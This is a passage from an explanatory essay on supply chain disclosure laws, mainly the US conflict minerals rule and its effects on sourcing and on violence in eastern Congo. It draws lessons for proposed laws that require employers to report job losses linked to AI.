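# What supply chain disclosure laws teach about reporting AI's effects on work and society

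## How a reporting law is supposed to change behaviour

Supply chain disclosure laws require companies to publish information about harms connected with making their products. Since 2010, lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Australia and elsewhere have used them against forced labour, other human rights abuses, and the trade in minerals that funds wars. They hoped that investors, customers and campaigners would use the information about a company's suppliers to press for better conduct, so that governments would not have to police mines and factories abroad, which is nearly impossible.

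Lawmakers are now using disclosure laws to deal with artificial intelligence too. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that New York has asked employers since 2025 to state on layoff notices whether AI played a part. Connecticut began to require something similar in October 2026, and a California law with the same aim takes effect in July 2027. A bill in Congress would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for some companies that build AI.

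Part of the motive for a reporting law is that too little is known about AI's effects on work. US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all cuts. But the experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) thought that AI might change the tasks people do at work more than it causes mass unemployment, so a count of layoffs may miss most of its effects. Should companies that build or use AI have to report its effects on jobs and society, and would the reports change anything? Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, had doubts about New York's form. He said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance on what counts.

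### Having to report and having to act

A *disclosure mandate* is a law that requires a company to publish or file information but not to change its conduct. A *due diligence duty* requires a company to look for harms connected with its business and act on them, and usually to report on what it did. *The Information Architecture of Corporate Accountability* (Eller, 2025) points out that a company complies with Britain's Modern Slavery Act even if its statement admits that it has taken no steps against slavery. The same company would breach France's Duty of Vigilance Law, which requires it to draw up a plan and carry it out.

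The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts laws in much the same way, with a separate category for measures that act on the product itself, such as the US ban on imports made with forced labour, which dates from 1930. It groups the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act with the due diligence laws because both acts require companies to assess and reduce the risks of certain systems. The American proposals on AI and jobs are mostly disclosure mandates, under which an employer that truthfully reports a thousand jobs lost to AI has fully complied.

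In practice, the distinction between a duty to report and a duty to act is less clear than the definitions suggest. Due diligence laws leave companies a good deal of freedom in how they look for harm, and Eller argues that this makes it hard for anyone to check whether they looked properly. Reports have the same weakness, so a duty to act may share some of the problems of a duty to report.

### The six links

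The standard account of how disclosure works comes from researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe an "action cycle" with six parts: a rule, the new information it produces, how users interpret that information, how they act on it, how the disclosing company interprets their response, and what the company does in turn. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) explain in *Full Disclosure* that they built the cycle to see where policies failed.

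Their best example of a cycle that works comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1997 adopted a rule requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. An inspector sets the grade using a 100-point checklist that covers things like rodent droppings and unwashed hands. Early research found that restaurants with high grades took in more money and those with a C took in less. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

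Supply chains stretch this cycle at both ends. In Los Angeles an inspector establishes the facts, whereas a supply chain law leaves that to the company, which may not know them. And in Los Angeles the diner who reads the grade is also the person it protects, whereas a miner or a seamstress will probably never see the report. A disclosure law of this sort therefore relies on a chain with six links:

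1. The company finds out what is happening.
2. It reports this truthfully.
3. Someone reads the report and compares it with others.
4. That reader can reward or punish the company.
5. The company changes what it does.
6. Conditions improve for the people concerned.

A company may struggle to find out the facts it has to report. A phone maker buys from an assembler, the assembler buys from component makers, and several contracts further back a smelter buys ore from a trader who may keep no record of the mine. The phone maker can send questionnaires up the chain and get nothing useful back. With AI, the company holds more of the facts itself, but they are harder to interpret. An employer knows how many people it dismissed, but even people inside the company may be unable to say whether the cause was AI or weak sales in a year when it also bought AI software. Deciding how far AI caused an outcome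 such as a layoff is called *attribution*. Hospitals faced a similar problem when US states required them to disclose medical errors. Fung and colleagues describe how it could take extensive investigation and expert judgment to tell an error from a treatment that went badly without one.

Once a company has the information, it must disclose it, but it chooses the wording. It can publish *boilerplate*, text so general that it would fit almost any company. It can also change how it calculates its figures. After US law required manufacturers to disclose their toxic pollution, some made what Fung and colleagues call "paper" changes, altering their definitions or estimating techniques. Usually nobody catches this because, as Eller notes, the substance of supply chain reports is largely beyond regulators' control. None of New York's layoff notices cited AI in the first year, which could be a failure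 to disclose or could mean that AI was not behind the layoffs, and the form alone is not enough to tell which.

Even if a report is true, somebody has to read it. Fung, Graham and Weil found that people use new information only if it helps them with something they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. US employers have had to give workers safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals since the 1980s, and one study found that workers could understand only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. A forced labour statement on a company's website, in a format that no other company uses, is even less likely to help someone choosing between two shirts.

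Another difficulty is that people may lack the power to act on what they learn. Labels on dangerous chemicals did little even for workers who understood them, partly because many found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use something else. A worker who learns from a layoff notice that software has replaced her has even less power, since she is already losing her job.

For AI and jobs, though, lawmakers often intend the reports for the government. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) presents that bill, which would require larger employers to report every year on AI and their workforce, as a source of data for planning retraining and later laws. This aim is more modest than changing what employers do, and it depends only on the first three links. A labour department could use an accurate count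 even if no employer changed its decisions, but an inaccurate count could be worse than none, because officials might send training money to the wrong places.

For a reporting law to change conduct, managers must notice readers' displeasure, care about it and be able to respond. A shirt company whose sales fall by one percent will struggle to tell whether its forced labour statement contributed. Managers may also respond by *diversion*, which means rerouting or relabelling an activity so that it falls outside the reporting rule. Fung and colleagues note that under the pollution rule some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

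However, companies often act before anyone has read their reports, which is probably the best argument for disclosure laws that have few readers. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier products well before the government required nutrition labels. Managers guessed what the public would think and acted in advance. A law can therefore have some effect even if no one reads the reports, as long as managers fear that someone might.

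The last link, from changed behaviour to the intended result, can fail even when the others hold. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective, meaning that it achieves its aim. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease, which was their purpose. Similarly, a supply chain disclosure law can lead a buyer to stop buying from a whole region to keep its report clean, which changes the buyer's conduct but leaves the region's miners with one less customer.

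If each of the six links held at four companies in five, independently of the others, all six would hold at about 26 percent of companies (0.8⁶). This figure is not a forecast, because the shortcut bypasses some links and real links are not independent, since a company that takes the trouble to find out is also more likely to report honestly. But the calculation suggests why a rule can look reasonable at every step and still accomplish little.

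### How researchers test the chain

Researchers have mostly used two methods, which look at different links. *Content analysis* scores what the reports say. For example, a researcher might collect 100 forced labour statements and draw up ten questions, such as whether the company names the countries its suppliers work in, gives the number of factories it inspected, and describes what it did when it found abuse. Two people would score each statement separately, then settle any differences. The average score might be four out of ten, rising to six three years later.

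The statements did improve, but a high score doesn't prove better conduct. One company may score nine because it hired a good consultant to write its statement, while its suppliers' workers remain in debt to the recruiters who placed them. Another may score three because its owner, who visits every factory in person, thinks reports are a waste of time. A company that looks harder for abuse may also find more of it, so an honest report can read worse than a careless one. Low scores are somewhat more informative, because a boilerplate statement gives outside readers nothing to act on, whatever the company may be doing quietly.

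Researchers use the term *real effects* for changes that a reporting rule causes beyond the reports themselves, either in what a company does or in conditions on the ground. Economists and accounting scholars study these effects as a distinct subject. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz of research on corporate social responsibility reports, covers effects on firms' behaviour, capital markets and people other than investors.

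The usual method is a before-and-after comparison with a *comparison group*: similar companies or places that the rule does not cover, which researchers use to estimate what would have happened without it. Take an invented law that covers clothing companies with more than 1,000 employees. Before the law, inspectors found 40 safety violations per 100 visits to these companies' supplier factories, and afterwards they found 30. On its own that looks like an improvement of ten. But at factories supplying slightly smaller companies, which the law left out, violations fell over the same years from 42 to 36, perhaps because local governments had tightened their own rules. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

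(30 − 40) − (36 − 42) = −4

The law gets credit for four fewer violations per 100 visits. The other six would probably have gone away regardless.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. If campaigners were already pressing the big brands harder than the small ones, the method overstates the law's effect. If big and small brands share factories, some of the law's benefit reaches the comparison group, and the method understates the effect. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which helps but does not prove that they would have continued to. They also need data on factory conditions that does not come from the companies' own reports, and such data is scarce. For AI, a good comparison group may be hard to find, since a rule that covers every large employer in a state leaves only small employers, or employers in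 other states, to compare them with.

### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream* means towards a product's suppliers and raw materials, and *downstream* means towards its users and the people its use affects. Laws on minerals and forced labour mainly concern the upstream side, so a company that sells a phone or a shirt has to ask where it came from.

A *developer* builds an AI model and offers it to others. A *deployer* is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an insurer that handles claims with it. AI also has an upstream supply chain, which includes the chips it runs on and the people who label its training data. But the current proposals mostly cover downstream effects on workers, job applicants and others once a deployer puts a system to use.

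A clothing brand has leverage over its suppliers because it pays them and can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. With AI, the deployer pays the developer and holds that leverage, so a developer that presses a deployer about layoffs is pressing its own customer. The developer may have records of the tasks people give its model but no way of knowing whether a user's employer then left a post unfilled. The deployer knows its own payroll but has trouble telling whether AI caused a change in it, and may have little wish to find out.

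The main laws and proposals, by the year in which lawmakers or officials adopted or introduced them, are these:

| Year | Law or proposal | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | US Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 | Report on minerals from the Congo region |
| 2010 | California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | Disclose efforts, if any, against slavery and trafficking |
| 2015 | UK Modern Slavery Act | Publish a yearly statement on slavery in the supply chain |
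| 2017 | French Duty of Vigilance Law | Write and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses |
| 2018 | Australian Modern Slavery Act | Report on slavery risks and the response to them |
| 2021 | German Supply Chain Act (in force 2023) | Analyse risks at suppliers and act on them |
| 2021 | New York City law on automated hiring tools | Commission a bias audit and publish a summary |
| 2024 | EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Find, prevent and end abuses, including at business partners |
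| 2025 | New York State layoff notice | State whether AI contributed to a layoff |
| 2025 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal bill) | Report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor |
| 2026 | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | State whether layoffs are connected with AI |
| 2026 | New York AI Labor Information Act (passed by the legislature) | Report yearly on AI and the workforce |
| 2026 | California SB 951 (in force July 2027) | Give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs |

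## Conflict minerals: what companies reported and how sourcing changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010, deals mostly with banks and financial markets, but Section 1502 concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from African mines. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo had long made money from these metals, for instance by charging miners to enter the mines, and campaigners told phone buyers in rich countries that they were helping to pay for the fighting. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, to make companies report on the trade, but did not ban it. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and the first reports came in 2014.

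### What a company has to do

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). A hypothetical company that makes cordless drills and has shares on a US stock exchange would first have to ask whether its drills contain any of the four metals, and whether the metal is needed to make the drill or for it to work. The answer is almost certainly yes, since there is tin in the solder, tungsten in the bits and probably tantalum in the electronics. The requirement would still apply if the company paid another firm to make the drills.

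Next the company carries out a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", a good-faith effort to find out whether the metal may have come from the Congo or one of the nine countries that border it. The SEC did not prescribe a method, and nearly every company uses a questionnaire. The drill company sends one to its motor supplier, which passes it to its own suppliers, and so on until it reaches someone who knows which smelter the tin came from, if it ever does. If the company finds no reason to think that its metal came from those ten countries, or if all of it was scrap, it describes the inquiry on a short form called Form SD and has nothing more to report that year.

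Otherwise the company must do due diligence, which means tracing the metal's source and chain of custody (the record of who held it at each stage) and checking whether armed groups profited. The company must follow a recognised framework, almost always the OECD's. It then attaches a conflict minerals report to Form SD that names the products, the smelters that processed the metal and the country of origin, and describes its efforts to find the mine.

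Section 1502 requires the drill company to investigate where its tin comes from and report what it finds, but not to buy its tin elsewhere. The company can be penalized for a false or misleading statement, but not for honestly reporting that its tin may come from a mine that a militia controls. The rule is therefore a disclosure mandate, even though it calls for due diligence.

### The sentence that the court struck out

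The original, harsher rule required a company that could not clear its products to state, in its report and on its own website, that they had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade association, sued. In April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule but held that this statement violated the First Amendment. The constitutional right to free speech also limits the government's power to make people say things, which American lawyers call compelled speech. Governments can usually make a business state plain facts about its goods, such as where it made them. The majority thought this phrase was different because it made a company pass moral judgement on its own products.

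The court struck down one required statement, and the SEC's staff then relaxed much more of the rule. Under their April 2014 guidance, companies did not have to use any of the rule's labels, and they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Hardly any company makes that claim, so audits are rare. GAO found that seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted one. After the final judgment in April 2017, the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence step.

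The 2017 statement did not repeal the rule, though people sometimes describe it that way. SEC staff told GAO that it does not bind the commission, which could still bring a case. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, most companies have kept attaching the full report, partly because it was unclear how to apply the statement and partly because they saw no reason to change a routine that worked. But some people GAO interviewed thought other companies had stopped filing because they no longer expected a penalty.

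The label was the part of the rule most like the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. A shopper or journalist could have used it to sort companies quickly. Without it, anyone comparing two drill makers has to read both reports.

### What the filings contain

GAO randomly sampled 100 of the 2023 filings, enough to estimate results for all filers to within about ten percentage points. It recorded the answers companies gave after their first inquiry and after due diligence.

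| Where did the minerals come from? | After the country-of-origin inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly the Congo or its neighbours | 47% | 33% |
| Somewhere else | 15% | 0% |
| Scrap or recycling only | 1% | 0% |
| The company could not tell | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

The first three rows of the middle column add up to the 63 percent of companies that reached a preliminary finding. That is 14 percentage points more than in 2015, but the increase came from companies saying that their minerals may have come from the region, which tells readers little. Nearly all of the companies went on to due diligence, and most of those ended up less certain. Only 15 percent of the companies that did due diligence reported whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, which was what Congress cared about, and all of those said no.

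Some of this vagueness exists because companies could not get reliable information. In the same sample, 95 percent of companies had surveyed their suppliers, but 43 percent complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies, and two-thirds mentioned the complexity of their supply chains or the lack of information about particular products. A supplier that sells thousands of components may list the smelters used for all of them, including those unconnected to the part the company buys. The Commerce Department also reported that it could not determine whether the minerals that smelters processed had financed armed groups.

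But a company that wants to say little can also use the difficulty as an excuse, with boilerplate saying that it "was unable to determine" the origin. Schwartz (2016), in *The Conflict Minerals Experiment*, reviewed more than 1,300 filings from the first year and closely read all of the more than 200 from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He concluded that the filings held too little information about supply chains for the law to work as Congress intended, and he blamed the drafting of the law, the SEC's rule and the companies' own efforts. He later told a House subcommittee, according to a press release on Newswise, that the rule was "a failure in its current form". First-year filings are probably the worst that a company will ever write, so his verdict might have been too early, but GAO's figures from nine years later suggest that it has held up fairly well, at least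 on origin.

### Smelters as a chokepoint

The most useful information in the filings turned out to be the names of smelters. Smelters are a *chokepoint*, a stage of the supply chain with few firms, through which most of the product passes. Relatively few plants turn ore into metal, compared with the thousands of mines that supply them and the huge number of manufacturers that use the metal. The smelter is also the last place where anyone can establish a mineral's origin, because melting destroys the chemical traces that tie ore to a particular mine.

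An industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative, therefore has independent assessors check smelters' sourcing and publishes a list of those that pass. The drill company can compare the smelters its suppliers name with this list, without knowing anything about the mines in North Kivu. GAO estimated that in 2023, 79 percent of filers used data from such a programme.

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, collected the smelter names that companies reported for the filing years 2014 to 2018. At the companies that gave usable figures, the average share of smelters with a certificate rose from 45 percent to 82 percent. The share of companies that had dropped risky smelters, or had a policy of doing so, rose from 45 percent in 2015 to 64 percent in 2017. These look like real effects, but fewer than half of filers named their smelters,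 and those that did were presumably the more conscientious ones. The average company's share could also rise without any change of supplier if its existing smelters passed an audit. This clearly happened often, since 64 of the 201 smelters in the sample had a certificate in 2014 and 195 of 287 had one in 2017. An existing smelter starting to check its ore is still an improvement, but it is a different change from a manufacturer moving its orders to another smelter.

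Baik and colleagues counted how many companies named each smelter in their filings before and after it was certified. After they allowed for trends in the smelter's country and its own fixed characteristics, a newly certified smelter appeared in about 23 more companies' filings than it otherwise would have. This is some evidence that buyers preferred certified metal. It is weaker evidence of how much they bought, because a company lists a smelter whether it gets 1 percent of its tin there or 90 percent. The average company listed 170 names, which suggests that many companies were passing on whatever their suppliers sent them.

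Baik and colleagues also tested whether companies reported better sourcing after more people downloaded their filings, using SEC download records with downloads by robots removed. An extra 100 downloads in a year was associated with a certified share about 1.2 percentage points higher two years later, and a probability of dropping risky smelters about 4.5 percent higher. They take this as a sign that companies change their sourcing to protect their reputations.

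The pattern is plausible, but the effect is small. The average filing had 84 downloads a year, which by this estimate would account for one percentage point, while the certified share rose by 37 points in four years. SEC downloads are only a rough measure of attention, since people can also read a report on the company's website or hear about it from a campaign group. Still, most of the improvement must have come from something that affected companies regardless of how many people read their reports.

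### Where the region's metal went

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on companies' own accounts. *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025), a working paper from the EU Tax Observatory, uses them to track exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the Congo and its neighbours. It excludes gold because gold is easy to smuggle and because Switzerland, which dominated the trade, did not fully report its transactions before 2012.

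Moreau-Kastler compared the region's exports of the three metals, before and after the law, with its exports of minerals that the rule does not cover, such as copper and cobalt, and then compared that difference with the same difference in the rest of the world. A slump in all African mining would also reduce copper exports, and a slump in the world tin market would also reduce other producers' tin exports, so neither would be counted as an effect of the law.

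By this measure, exports to ordinary trading partners were 76.5 percent lower between 2010 and 2017 than they would otherwise have been, about the same effect as a 25 percent tariff. The reporting rule applied to American companies, but it also altered trade between Africa and Asia. Exports fell by 64 percent to the United States and by similar amounts to Japan, China and Indonesia, where many of the smelters that serve US companies operate. Producers of the same metals elsewhere sold 22 percent more.

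The 76 percent figure has since been cited without the qualification that it excludes what Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens, jurisdictions that took a growing share of the trade. Across all destinations, the estimated fall is still large, but it varies so much between countries that it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By weight, the region's exports dropped to 60 percent of their 2009 level in 2011 and were back at the 2009 level by 2017.

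Much of the drop came before the SEC had written a rule or received any reports. This fits the pattern of companies acting early because they fear what readers will think. However, the Congolese president also suspended mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so the early drop had at least two causes. A comparison with copper cannot easily separate them because most Congolese copper comes from elsewhere in the country. Exports stayed below the benchmark long after the ban ended, and the law is a better explanation for those later years.

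Moreau-Kastler defines a legal haven as a place whose laws make it easy to conceal who is trading what, for example because it allows shell companies or refuses to cooperate with foreign investigators. The working paper counts the most opaque quarter of 191 territories as legal havens. Their average share of the region's exports of the three metals, by volume, rose from 41 percent before 2010 to 56 percent afterwards. The extra trade went mainly to Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Malaysia rather than to hubs such as Hong Kong and Dubai. Those four countries have metal industries that can mix ore from different places and sell the result as local metal. US imports of the three metals from legal havens roughly doubled relative to the comparison trade, so some of the region's ore was probably still reaching American products indirectly.

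The size of this diversion is easy to misread. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin 2025), a policy note on the research, describes 24 percent as a share of the decline in one place and as a share of all the regulated trade in another. In the working paper it is a share of the decline, and a revised version lowers it to 18 percent. For every $100 of metal that ordinary partners would have bought from the region without the law, they bought $23.50. The paper's trade model implies that they would have bought about $37 if legal havens had not been available. So rerouting accounts for about $14 of the $76.50 decline, or 18 percent, and the rest would have happened without the havens.

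Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin count identifying the industry's smelters and refiners among the rule's main achievements. Before the rule, the OECD and US authorities had publicly identified about 180 smelters and refiners of these metals, and companies' reports raised the number to 1,041. The actual increase may be smaller, because some of the 1,041 are probably traders or duplicates under other names. When Baik and colleagues matched the names in the filings against the industry's reference list, they found 301 smelters, including gold refiners.

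### Why sourcing changed although buyers did not react

Congress had hoped that customers and investors would punish the worst companies. To see whether they did, one researcher coded three years of filings by the risk they implied that the company was helping to fund the conflict. Companies whose filings implied a higher risk had higher revenues and better stock performance than those with lower-risk filings, and over time more companies reported the higher risk. Readers may have taken a candid filing as a sign that a company was honest, or that it put profit first.

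A more ordinary explanation may be that big, successful electronics companies use more of these metals and also have the staff to find out that some of them come from central Africa. The association therefore cannot show that candour benefited companies. But it is evidence against the idea that the market was punishing companies for bad answers, and Moreau-Kastler's sales figures are consistent with it. Sales at companies under the rule fell by about 3 percent compared with others in their sectors. The fall was slightly greater at companies that said their metals did not come from the region than at those that could not rule it out, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

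Consumers and investors both reacted badly when companies were publicly linked to suppliers involved in conflict mining, according to preliminary results in *Market Response to Conflict Sourcing*, a conference paper covering 178 announcements between 2007 and 2023 that named the companies. *Mandated social disclosure* (2019) found that share prices also fell in response to the first conflict minerals filings, but fell less for companies that disclosed more. An accusation against a named company is easy to understand, while people have little to be angry about when a company reports that it surveyed its suppliers and could not determine where its minerals came from.

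The pressure on smelters most likely came from other companies. Even a motor supplier with no concern about the Congo has a reason to answer the drill maker's questionnaire and pass the questions upstream, because it wants to keep the account. A smelter then receives questions from hundreds of customers at once and can answer them all with a single audit. Companies told GAO that they kept reporting after 2017 for fear of losing business, and one filer had removed every smelter that failed the industry standard. Larger companies have more of this leverage. According to its abstract, the dissertation *Socially responsible sourcing and shareholder wealth* similarly found that companies were more likely to source responsibly when their major corporate customers were socially responsible.

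Managers' fear of exposure probably also helps, as it did with the toxic pollution figures. A company that sees what happened to the firms in those 178 announcements may clean up its supply chain before it is exposed, and the data would then show a change in sourcing with no reaction from buyers.

A smelter can satisfy a questionnaire and earn a certificate in more than one way. It can buy Congolese ore from mines where inspectors have found no armed groups, and pay for the tracking, or it can buy from Indonesia or Bolivia instead. Either choice improves a customer's report, so a rising share of certified smelters does not show which one smelters are making. The early collapse in exports suggests that many buyers stopped buying Congolese ore. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Baik and colleagues see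 a later recovery, with more certified mines and rising exports from the Congo, though GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence there.

Auditing at the smelter chokepoint has also become somewhat less effective. People in the industry told GAO that some smelters had withdrawn from the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers fall outside the SEC's rule. A smelter that sells mostly to those customers can ignore the questionnaires.

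### What it cost, and who wants to end it

Companies complained about the expense from the start. Trellis' *Tracing conflict minerals proves elusive and expensive* estimates first-year costs at $710 million across roughly 1,260 filers, or about $560,000 each. Part of that estimate comes from Assent Compliance, which sells compliance software and so benefits if compliance looks expensive. But the average is within the SEC's own projection of $429,000 to $657,000 per company to set up a system, after which annual costs would drop to between $34,000 and $101,000.

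Moreau-Kastler estimated the cost from company accounts. Administrative costs rose by 2.8 percent at companies that had to file the full report, which the working paper converts to about $30,000 a year. For companies that could file the short form, the estimated change was not statistically different from zero. The dollar figure is hard to accept because it implies that the average filer spends about $1.1 million a year on administration. By the paper's own figures, filers had average sales of around $7 billion, and companies that size spend far more on administration. A 2.8 percent increase would therefore be millions of dollars per company, which is too much for one annual report, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes at these firms. The SEC's range is probably the better guide.

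The rule was still in force in mid-2026. The newsletter note *Conflict Minerals* (2026) reported in March no changes in the past year and a filing deadline of June 1. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reported no notable regulatory change since the staff statement of April 2017.

On June 2, 2026, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to consider terminating the conflict minerals disclosure requirement, or at least revising or waiving it. They cited its cost, Schwartz's assessment of the filings and GAO's findings on violence. They also argued that the rule had driven American companies out of central Africa and left its minerals to China, a strategic objection more than a humanitarian one. The National Association of Manufacturers, which failed to overturn most of the rule in court, has made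 a similar request to the State Department. The committee has also sent the full House a bill, *H.R. 7085* (2026), that would repeal section 1502.

To end the requirement, the President would need to find that armed groups no longer take part in the mineral trade and profit from it. In June 2024, UN experts reported that the rebel group M23 and others controlled the trade in part of North Kivu, which would make that finding difficult to justify. The letter expresses hope that the 2025 peace agreement between the Congo and Rwanda, which the United States helped to broker, has changed this. To waive the requirement, the President would only have to determine that a waiver serves national security. The SEC would then have to suspend or revise the rule for up to two years.

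## Conflict minerals: what happened in eastern Congo

Congress hoped that the conflict minerals rule would deprive armed groups of money and make eastern Congo less violent. Most researchers who have tested this found that violence did not fall after the law passed and became more common around gold mines. They disagree about what happened to violence around mines that produce tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3T" minerals), and about how much of the change to blame on the law.

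### Comparing places when the law covers all of them

The law applies to every mine in the Congo, so no Congolese district can serve as an unaffected comparison group. The neighbouring countries are also unsuitable, because the law covers them and they are far less violent. Researchers have therefore compared parts of eastern Congo that the law probably affected strongly with parts it probably affected less.

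Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, devised the comparison that most later studies use. They counted a territory (a district roughly equivalent to a US county) as strongly affected if the Congolese president banned mining there in 2010 or if it appeared on a US State Department map of conflict mining zones. Of eastern Congo's 70 territories, 27 met this definition. They used ACLED, a conflict database based mainly on news and aid agency reports, to record whether a battle or looting took place in each territory each month. They then checked whether the gap in violence between the 27 territories and the other 43 widened after the law passed in July 2010.

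The comparison has to account for the price of gold, which more than tripled in real terms between 2004 and 2015. Armed groups would fight harder for a more valuable mine even without an American law, so the models include world mineral prices and the number of mines in each territory.

The method still measures only the difference between two groups of territories that the law covers. Parker and Vadheim thought it likely that the method understates the law's effect, because armed groups may have moved from the 27 territories into the other 43 and raised violence there too. But the gap could also have widened because the law calmed the other 43, a possibility the SEC's staff raised in a letter that GAO published with *Conflict Minerals*.

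### What the studies found

Parker and Vadheim followed events to 2012 and found that battles had shifted from 3T areas towards gold areas. They also found that the law had made looting of civilians at least 143 percent more likely. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) quote this figure in *More legislation, more violence?* and then test the result on better data. The original list of 659 mines probably favoured places that survey teams could reach easily. Two years might also be too short to judge the law's effect, because armed groups that had lost their mining income might take longer to run out of money for weapons.

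Stoop and colleagues used a list of 2,282 mines and followed conflict events to 2015. Before the law, a strongly affected territory had a battle in 12.7 percent of months on average. In a territory with the average number of gold mines, 47, the law raised this by about 5.6 percentage points, or 44 percent. That is one more month with a battle every year and a half. Looting became 51 percent more likely and violence against civilians 28 percent more likely. There was no significant increase in any of the three in territories without gold mines.

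*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the Congo through 2016. The number of workers at the 3T mines that survey teams visited fell by 42 to 51 percent.

Baik and colleagues, whose work on smelters showed companies improving their sourcing, found a more favourable result. They used data from 2010 to 2019 and treated 2014, when companies filed their first reports, as the start of the policy. The average number of conflicts in the mining regions of the Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35 percent relative to other regions. Within eastern Congo, however, conflict became less likely in territories with many 3T mines and more likely in territories with many gold mines.

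In *Conflict Minerals*, GAO applied Parker and Vadheim's approach to 90 territories and cities from July 2004 to December 2022. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. In strongly affected territories with the average number of gold mines, about 75, the probability of any violent event in a given month rose by 69 percent, from roughly 14 percent to 24 percent. The uncertainty range for that increase is wide, from 43 to 95 percent. The probability of a battle about doubled.

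These figures measure whether any violence occurred in a month, not how much. GAO's staff told the SEC that by a "spread" of violence they meant a similar amount over a larger area. When GAO counted events instead, gold mines were still associated with more violence in most versions of the model, but not all.

GAO used a different method, synthetic control, to study the Congo's neighbours. For each of eight neighbours, it built a weighted mix of other poor countries that resembled the neighbour before 2010 in violence, income, ethnic diversity and dependence on natural resources. It then compared violence in the neighbour and in the mix for five years after the law passed. To see what gaps could arise by chance, GAO repeated the exercise for countries that the law does not cover. The gaps for the Congo's neighbours were not unusually large, so the law probably made little difference to violence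 there.

### One piece of evidence, published twice

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) and the GAO report should count as one study. Both report increases of 69 percent for any violence and 102 percent for battles, over the same period and the same 90 territories and cities, and their results tables match. GAO names all four of the paper's authors among the staff who made key contributions to its report, although the paper gives their affiliation only as the US federal government.

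After the SEC's staff objected, GAO toned down its claims about cause and wrote of an "association" between the rule and the spread of violence. Rockmore and colleagues report the same estimates but write that the law contributed to that spread.

Both publications report no measurable effect around 3T mines, which is true of the main calculation. But when the researchers sorted territories into four groups by number of 3T mines, violence was less likely in the groups with the fewest and the most mines than in strongly affected territories with none. The text of GAO's appendix describes this result as an increase in violence, and Rockmore and colleagues repeat that description, but the tables and a footnote elsewhere in GAO's report show a decrease. GAO's evidence is therefore somewhat closer to Baik and colleagues' than its summary suggests, but it is not strong, since the two middle groups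 showed no clear change.

| Study | Data | Start date | Around gold mines | Around 3T mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | More battles | Battles shifted away |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | Battles 44% more likely | No clear increase, perhaps less looting |
| Bloem | 2004–2016 | July 2010 | Armed groups may have moved there | Armed groups may have moved away, fewer workers |
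| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2014 | More conflict | Less conflict |
| GAO, and Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | Battles 102% more likely | No consistent effect |

### Why armed groups turned to gold

In September 2010, less than two months after the law passed, President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema for six months. The ban was officially about conflict minerals, but some scholars think the government mainly wanted to control unlicensed diggers, many of whom worked on land that industrial companies held.

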